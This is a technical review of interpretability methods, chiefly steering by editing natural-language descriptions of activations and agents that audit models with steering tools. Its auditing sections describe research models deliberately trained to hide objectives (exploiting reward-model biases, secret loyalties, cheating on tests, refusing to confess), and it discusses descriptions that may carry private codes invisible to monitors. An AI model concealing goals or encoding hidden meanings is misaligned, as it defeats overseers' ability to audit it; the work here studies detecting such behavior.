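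The wording of the question also matters. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were no better than chance, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic cases from the others fairly well. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that scoring each possible answer directly was more accurate than the other methods they tried. Gradient steering uses these probabilities, so it can benefit from information missing from the oracle's answer. But if "No" already has a probability of 0.99, the gradient in the small example is only a fiftieth of what it is at 0.5. A user who wants less bias might therefore do better to ask "Is the assistant impartial?" and steer towards "Yes".

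## Editing a written description of an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description and then turns the description back into an activation. If a person edits the description before it is converted back, the rebuilt activation changes, and the difference can serve as a steering vector. The user rewrites a few sentences about what the target model is representing, rather than supplying a question and a desired answer as with a LatentQA decoder.

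Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They mainly use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to read activations, including for agents that do auditing. They also edited the descriptions to check that these have some connection to what the target model does.

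### How the two models learn

An NLA consists of two models. The activation verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

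At the start of training, software cuts texts off at random points and records the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and writes a guess about what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. Claude never sees the activations, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to write plausible summaries of the text.

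In the second stage, which needs no guesses, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate ĥ. The verbalizer's reward for each description is −‖h − ĥ‖², and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

This reward doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned from Claude. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

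Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. If the activations and reconstructions all have length 1, this error corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.925.

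The first stage of training usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the Claude NLAs finished training at 0.6 to 0.8. Training takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the second stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

### From rewritten text to a steering vector

To make an edit, the verbalizer first describes the activation h at one token. A person rewrites the description, and the reconstructor processes both versions:

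Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Suppose h is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The original text gives the reconstruction (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) and the edited text gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), so Δ is (0, −0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. At a strength α of 0.5, software adds (0, −1.5, 2), a vector of length 2.5 in the direction of Δ, and the activation becomes (3, 2.5, 2).

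Adding Δ, the difference between the edited and original reconstructions, to the real activation preserves information that the description left out. With an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would lose that information. Taking the difference also cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share.

A drawback of the rescaling is that changing one word of the description produces a vector of the same length as rewriting all of it. The text therefore sets only the vector's direction, and someone still has to choose α.

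### Changing a planned rhyme

Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break before the second line, the verbalizer described a comic verse that would probably end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every related word in the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They added the resulting vector only at the line break.

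One edited completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common. But the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The layer may be part of the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried patching in the edited reconstruction itself, scaled to the length of the original activation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning. These results come from different models, so they can't isolate the effect of the layer, but they suggest that a correct description at the wrong layer may give a weak edit.

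### Changing a reward to a penalty

In the second test, Opus 4.6 received a system prompt containing a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

The verbalizer's descriptions did mention that even numbers were rewarded, especially at the ">" that closed the line of code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five descriptions of that token and changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, so "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the five differences between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions, then added the resulting vector at that token. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model returned odd numbers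 more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

The number test is better evidence than the rhyme test. The edited description of the poem contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without affecting any plan. In the number test, the edit introduced the word "penalty", and the answers changed from even to odd. To make that change, the target model had to combine the edited information with the rest of the prompt. The edit therefore seems to have changed something the model uses when it chooses a number.

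It is less clear what the edit acted on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret it as the model's belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading, in which the vector works like an extra prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The model would then respond the same way whether the original activation held a belief, a record of its instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

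Still more simply, the vector may have only weakened the information about the reward. The user had asked for an odd number, and without a reward the model always complied, so erasing that information would produce odd numbers just as a penalty would. A random vector is a poor control for this because it is unlikely to erase any particular piece of information.

The effect is also fragile. The size of the reward in the system prompt strongly affected how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and the original behavior did not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public API.

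### VERS: one direction from 35 edited descriptions

Both Claude tests edited one token in one prompt. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, turned the same kind of edit into a direction that works on new questions. The aim was to shorten the reasoning that some models write before they answer, in which they often stop to check their work with a paragraph beginning "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and built the direction as follows:

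1. Vitenko chose one correct solution to a competition problem. It contained 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph started with an expression of doubt.
2. The verbalizer described the activation at each of these breaks. The last passage of a description predicts the text to come, for example "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?"
3. Software replaced that last passage with a fixed one, which predicts a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." It left the other passages alone.
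4. The reconstructor processed the original and edited versions, giving 35 differences δ₁ to δ₃₅. Software scaled each to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the average to length 1.

The result is the direction N:

N = m/‖m‖, where m = (δ₁/‖δ₁‖ + … + δ₃₅/‖δ₃₅‖)/35

When the model works on a new question, software changes its activation at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h → h + α‖h‖N

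Vitenko used α = 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation. Because neither half of the NLA runs at this stage, the method takes little compute to apply, but it also adds the same edit at every break, whether or not the model was about to check anything.

Before averaging, Vitenko tested single edits at a quarter of that strength. Some had the replacement text above, and others had a text predicting "Wait, let me double-check that." The table gives the share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt:

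| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction the edited text described, unless the model was already at its limit in that direction. Because all the vectors had the same length, this is the clearest sign in Vitenko's experiments that the meaning of the text matters.

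### Shorter answers, and what they cost

On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, VERS cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko compared it with a direction built without any text. That direction is the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait" paragraphs, taken from 297 correct solutions. A third method was a prompt asking for concise answers. Each cell gives the tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

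| Questions | VERS | Difference of averages | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all | 45.8% / −0.82 | – | 34.9% / −0.09 |
| GSM8K, 997 easier questions | 42.9% / −0.78 | 26.8% / −0.30 | 37.0% / −0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 31.3% / −3.05 | 20.1% / −1.45 | 23.9% / −1.75 |
| 128 competition problems | 14.1% / −7.0 | 9.3% / −5.7 | – |

VERS saved the most tokens in every row and also lost the most accuracy. On MATH-500, it saved about 10% of tokens for each point of accuracy it lost, while the other two methods saved about 14%. Random vectors of the same magnitude did not shorten the answers, so the savings come from the vector's direction.

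In a smaller test, the VERS direction and the difference of averages each removed about 90% of the doubting paragraphs, but VERS cut the typical length of the reasoning by 55%, compared with 27% for the difference of averages, so VERS is not just a stronger version of the same direction. The accuracy results in that test were too uncertain to say which was better overall.

Full strength was probably too much. On 400 other MATH questions, halving the strength reduced the token savings only from 32.2% to 29.8%, while the loss of accuracy fell from 3.12 points to 1.62. On the competition problems, half strength still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. At full strength, the model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at these problems, although the edited text contained no instruction to do so.

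A linear map fitted between models transferred N to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. There, N reduced token use by 30% to 35% on the 400 MATH questions but lowered scores on competition problems by 3.2 to 5.6 points. Vitenko suspects that scores fall on hard problems because the models need more of their checks there. One of the 35 paragraphs of doubt used to make N was useful, because the model had calculated an area of 624 when the problem stated that it was 288.

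Vitenko tried to preserve useful checks by building a direction only from doubts that left a correct answer unchanged. This direction was almost identical to one built from all doubts, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Skipping the edit whenever a classifier predicted a useful check saved fewer tokens than skipping it at random and preserved no more accuracy.

### Does VERS need the descriptions?

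Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer contributes anything. One could test this by giving the reconstructor two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing, and using the difference between their reconstructions as the vector. If that vector worked as well as N, the descriptions of real activations would be unnecessary. VERS would then be a text-to-vector editor like HyperSteer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name as the closest precedent for their reconstructor.

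Some of Vitenko's results suggest that the handwritten version might work. Directions built from different solutions and breaks had cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.999, so it hardly mattered which activations the verbalizer described. The wording of the replacement passage mattered more, since five paraphrases gave directions with an average similarity of only 0.754.

Another result suggests that the original descriptions do matter. Vitenko built a second direction from the same 35 breaks, using the text that predicts a double-check. It did not increase doubt at any of three strengths. Subtracting N did increase doubt. At a quarter of full strength, it raised the number of doubting paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2. The new direction was almost perpendicular to N, although the two replacement texts have nearly opposite meanings.

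The likely reason is that all 35 descriptions came from points just before the model expressed doubt. Many already predicted that doubt, so the edit had little left to change. The same replacement text had worked in the single-edit test, at breaks where the model was not about to express doubt. The effect of an edit therefore depends on both the original text and the replacement, and someone who writes only the replacement may not anticipate the result.

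### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. The description of the carrot poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this example and recommends relying on themes instead of single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that false details were usually related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

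In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The descriptions were still informative enough that another model, reading only the description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

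When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs, the share of unsupported claims in the descriptions rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that this share stayed roughly constant on Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will make the descriptions more truthful.

Part of the explanation is that the reconstructor only needs enough information to tell one activation from another. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points to an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for false descriptions in the first stage of training. Fewer than 1% of the resulting NLA's claims were plausible, but it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained normally. The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which helps identify the activation.

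*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in the descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Software replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is probably too low, because the test also missed most cases in a check where the activation was known to contain the topic.

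This matters for editing because a small correction to a description may barely change the reconstruction. Δ is then very short, and the edit rule scales it up to the same length as any other vector, which also amplifies any accidental effect of the new wording. Changing every mention of the rabbit, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, is probably safer than changing one.

Activations from reasoning text are even harder to reconstruct. Vitenko's NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on written reasoning, which is where VERS takes its descriptions. VERS still shortened the reasoning, so a steering vector can be useful without an accurate reconstruction, and VERS's success is weak evidence that the 35 descriptions were accurate.

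### Private meanings

The words might also mean something different to the two models than they do to a reader. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every rabbit and "rabbit" for every mouse, and the reconstructor reversed the swap. The FVE would stay the same, but a user who changed "mouse" to "rabbit" would push the target model towards mice. Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can show whether the words carry their ordinary meanings.

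Dingeto found that codes of this kind can develop unintentionally. In all five small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, some of the verbalizer's false statements were important for the reconstruction. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer used these statements much less but still relied on the true ones, so the verbalizer and its original reconstructor had evidently developed their own convention.

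The evidence on full-sized NLAs is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and each change lowered the FVE only slightly. Dingeto likewise found that reconstructions from the released Qwen NLA stayed accurate after paraphrasing but became much worse when software hid the content words. These tests make it unlikely that the models hide information in punctuation or word order. But they would not detect a code like the rabbit and mouse swap, because a good paraphrase or French translation would preserve it.

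Denamganaï tested for such codes by using a reconstructor from a different NLA. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rebuilt activations from the descriptions as well as the original reconstructor did, but for Gemma-3-12B the original did better. The steering tests on Claude are also relevant, because when "mouse" in the text leads to "mouse" in the poem, the reconstructor must be using something close to the word's ordinary meaning.

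That evidence applies to the reconstructor, because Δ is computed entirely from its outputs for two texts. It does not show that the verbalizer's original description was true. A vector from "rewarded" to "penalized" might have the same effect even if the rest of the description were largely invented.

### Newer tests of the verbalizer

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the verbalizer by changing activations and checking whether its text changed to match. For word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer.

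Across four open models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy, and hardly any named the subtracted word. Association with the third word doesn't fully explain this result. In analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the fourth word, the combined activation produced it in 77% to 82% of descriptions. The descriptions therefore reflect even artificial changes to an activation quite well for single concepts, though most of the detailed claims in the same NLAs' descriptions are made up.

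*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that descriptions can also contain information that the target model fails to report. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate with a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could judge these better from the text alone, so the advantage may be specific to weaker models.

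The descriptions do worse when a reader has to tell a true statement from a similar false one. Denamganaï gave a language model one correct account of a conversation and fluent alternatives with one or two wrong details. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the model scored 12% with descriptions from the Qwen NLA and about 25% with those from the Gemma one. With the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

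In another of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the target model's answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activation when this had happened, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, so they contained no text about it that someone could edit to remove its influence.

Researchers have begun to change the training. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but the average is (0, 0) with or without it, so the best possible squared error doesn't change and the verbalizer gets no reward. Their Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the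 noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same description rules out (0, 1) and leaves (1, 0). On three models, Flow-NLA slowed the growth of false claims and kept much of the gain in useful information.

Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reduce false claims in the descriptions. For the last 50 steps of training, the judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but the verbalizer also became less likely to name a concept that the researchers had injected into the target model with a steering vector. Using the judge for longer made the descriptions vague. An injected concept is absent from the text by design, so a verbalizer trained to stay close to the text may be less useful for checking whether an edit worked.

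## Agents that plan and run interventions with tools

HyperSteer and FLAS turn an instruction directly into a change to the target model's activations. An agent, which is a general language model with access to tools, instead plans an intervention and then uses its tools to run it.

A typical run goes as follows:

1. A person states a goal, such as finding out what one part of the target model does, and describes the available tools.
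2. The agent writes a tool call, for example a request to patch a certain layer at a certain token with the activation from another prompt.
3. Ordinary software makes the edit, runs the target model and returns the outcome as text.
4. The agent revises its hypothesis, then requests another experiment or writes its report.

The agent outputs only text, so it needs no training on the target model's activations. It needs only new tool descriptions for each new target model, whereas HyperSteer needs new training. But an agent is slow, and it may settle on a plausible but wrong answer.

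These agents also usually have a different goal from models that edit activations to follow an instruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes agents that use probes, sparse autoencoders and patching to explain models, audit them and intervene in them. Most of the published tests cover explaining and auditing, where the agent edits activations to learn something and then reports it.

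### An agent that explains circuits

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, the sets of components in a model that carry out particular tasks. Most of the components in these circuits are attention heads, the units that perform attention in each layer. In the best-known task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

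The agent receives 20 example prompts and a list of the components in a circuit that someone else has already found. It must describe what each component does. It has four tools, none of them for steering. They let it patch a component, see which tokens a head attends to, number the tokens in a prompt, and use the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model into next-token probabilities.

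In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests experiments to test them. It can also write its own prompts. To check whether one head responded to grammatical roles or to people giving things, it replaced Mary and John with a company and a client. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

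Haklay and colleagues chose six tasks that human researchers had already analyzed, whose circuits have 8 to 64 components. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published explanations. The agent's results agreed with the published work fairly often, but rarely completely.

A much simpler system did about as well. It gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results, including patches from randomly chosen prompts, and asked for a description in a single pass. By this measure, letting the agent plan its own experiments did not consistently help.

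### Why agreement with published findings is weak evidence

The measure itself may be flawed, because Claude Opus 4.1 could answer at least one task from memory. When Haklay and colleagues prompted it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory.

This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used its own wording, and still made mistakes. It could also guess the answer. For a task about which object is in which box, it proposed an algorithm close to the published one without running anything. Another task has only two published explanations, so a random guess between them would be right about half the time.

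To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy fell sharply for both systems once the noise level α exceeded 0.7. Noise would make little difference if Claude were only recalling the paper, so recall alone cannot explain the scores. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have identified the real pattern despite the noise. At α = 0.6, a scrambled value can outweigh the real one in a single result, but the real pattern can still be detected across results because it recurs while the scrambling varies.

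The published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support the label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

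### A test that swaps weights

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the target model's output. This test changes weights as well as activations, but only to measure how similar two heads are.

A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream (OV). The test swaps each set separately and measures how far the next-token probabilities move, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions:

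distance between two heads = ½ × (shift from swapping KQ + shift from swapping OV)

A silhouette score then compares each head's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the average scores for five of the tasks:

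| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on all five circuits but usually scored well below the human researchers. The agent did better than the single pass on the two Mary and John circuits and slightly worse on the other three, so this test doesn't show a clear benefit from planning either. Scores varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the published groups, so the score could help a researcher choose among runs.

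The test checks whether the right heads are grouped together, but not whether the description of the group is correct. It also can't detect recall, because an agent that had memorized the published groups would get the same score as those groups. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead builds its benchmark on InterpBench, a collection of models that researchers trained to contain known circuits, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

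### An agent that reads steered text

Steering can also supply an agent with evidence. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked a GPT-5-based agent to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word.

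For each model, software ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Software then added a multiple of δ at every token while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. An automatic search chose the highest strength at which at least eight out of ten answers were still coherent. When the cat-loving model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its steered answer began with a "cozy cat coffee".

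The agent started with steered and unsteered answers to 20 such requests, along with lists of the words most closely associated with δ. It could look up more of this prepared material, question both versions of the model, or call the generate_steered tool to produce new steered text. It had at most 15 turns and a small budget of interactions for questions and new steered text. One interaction meant sending one prompt to both versions of the model.

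A comparison agent had the same 20 requests with ordinary answers, and none of the material based on δ. GPT-5 mini graded the final reports from 1 to 5 against the true purpose of the fine-tuning:

| Agent | Interactions | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steered text and word lists | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With steered text and word lists | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

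The agent with the extra material did far better with a tenth of the budget. However, its 91% success rate is based on a low threshold, a grade of 2. For a model trained on false facts, that grade requires identifying only the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require the specific false claims.

Most of the advantage was present with no interactions, when the agent could only read what the software had prepared. Five interactions added nine percentage points, but the agent could use them for ordinary questions as well as for steering, and it didn't design the vector. The result is therefore much better evidence of how informative steered text and word lists are than of how well an agent plans interventions.

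The task was also unusually easy. Minder and colleagues think training on a single narrow subject leaves an artificially strong trace. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training left no clear trace of this kind.

### Steering as an auditing tool

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared steering with other tools on models that conceal what they have learned. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 target models.

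The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model. In each test except the baseline, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

For each question, the steering tool returned a normal answer and a steered one. One version of the tool used an "honesty" vector, computed from pairs of honest and dishonest answers. The other used a vector computed by comparing ordinary answer openings with ones that tend to bring out confessions.

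Steering with the honesty vector reduced the share of runs in which the agent found the hidden behavior from 35.5% with chat alone to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following up these false confessions. The confession vector was more useful, and the agent did better with it than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

The most successful tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers, without reading or changing any activations. The best of these had the target model continue raw text outside the chat format, and with it the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. When the agent had to write the raw text itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

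Tools that read or edit activations helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behavior from documents and were trained less strongly not to confess it. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the tools lowered it by three to four points.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for what happens when a tool produces useful evidence but the agent ignores or misreads it. For instance, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated at programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar problem with activation oracles, which have not given agents clear gains.

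These results may depend as much on Haiku 4.5 as on steering. It is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. The researchers also fixed the vectors and the layer, so the agent chose only the questions. An agent free to choose its edits could make better ones or generate more false leads.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. Its agents design test inputs and select SAE features, and the benchmark then checks whether those features steer the target model's text. A good edit must change the meaning without causing gibberish, ignored instructions or broken formatting. The paper describes this as the most rigorous test of such agents.

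### Agents that read activations without editing them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent one of their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to read activations, but no way to edit them. They based the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because that model didn't know the published study of the target model. This was a precaution against the kind of recall that affected the circuit agent.

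The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. It had been trained on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One such bias was favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find a few odd habits.

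In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the answer, and read descriptions of the model's activations during that answer. Some descriptions presented the behavior as an example of known reward-model biases. Agents with an NLA could find the hidden motive without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and SAEs did not help.

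The NLA's advantage depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it quickly found the invented ones, and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it tended to search the later stages, where it expected to find the problem, and the NLA helped. The NLA made the agent more likely to connect the odd habits it found to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number it found.

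This test used only one target model, and the NLA began as a copy of it, so the NLA inherited the target's knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The clause was reasonable, but it probably helped agents with an NLA more than agents that could only search the data.

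If a description mentions reward-model biases, that information is probably present in the activations, but it may not be what causes the chocolate in the recipes. An agent could test this with the NLA's reconstructor, which turns descriptions back into activations. It could remove the biases from the description, steer with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, and see whether the recipes change.

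### Could an agent predict a patch before making it?

An agent with thousands of possible edits might save time by predicting which ones would matter. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make such predictions for patching in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Suppose the target model is completing "Paris is the capital of", and software replaces part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The predictor receives the prompt, the location of the patch and the new activation, then predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be.

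The target model was Qwen3-8B, and its weights stayed frozen. Li and colleagues compared a trained copy of Qwen3-8B with a trained Llama model and with an untrained Qwen3-8B. Half of the patches changed the answer. The first column is an F1 score, which balances missed changes against false alarms:

| Predictor | Whether the answer changes | What the answer is | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 80.2 | 71.0% | 64.0% |
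| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 73.9 | 65.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 24.4 | 18.8% | 5.0% |

The untrained model could hardly predict the effects of patches to its own activations, so an ordinary agent would probably be poor at predicting what an edit will do, even when it is the same model as its target. Training improved the predictions greatly, especially when the predictor was a copy of the target. Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to use information about itself that another model lacks.

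A predictor this accurate could narrow a search but not replace it. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible patches change the answer, and the predictor classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would flag 8 of the 10 that change the answer, along with 198 that don't. The agent would then test 206 patches instead of 1,000, and would miss two that change the answer.

For simple patches, prediction may not even save compute. The predictor needs the activation from the second prompt, so the target model has to process that prompt first. Making the real patch then takes only one more run of the target model, which may use no more compute than the prediction. Prediction would be more valuable for edits that take a lot of compute to check, such as steering that has to be evaluated with many long answers and a judge. Li and colleagues did not train the predictor on such edits or connect it to an agent.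 They recommend checking such predictions with real experiments whenever the stakes are high.

### What experiment software records

To check an agent's report, a person needs to know exactly which edits the agent made. General software for experiments on activations can supply part of this record. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that divides an experiment into steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations, editing them and scoring the output. Each step stores its results under a name that later steps can use. These results can include the prompts, recorded activations, answers before and after an edit, and scores.

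Murano also gives each component a standard address. For example, L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1 means the query part of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token. Standard addresses are useful when an agent combines libraries that number or name components differently.

Murano's record is incomplete. If two steps use the same name, the later result replaces the earlier one, with a warning. An agent that tried five strengths under one name would keep only the fifth result. Saving skips any type of result that Murano can't store. Settings such as the strength of an edit are part of the step, not the shared results, so a reader also needs the code to see them.

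Keeping the raw answers is useful because a score can hide what an edit did. Bayat Makou and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature for California. At the highest strength, all four answers collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". These answers might count as successes if they were scored only for the concept.

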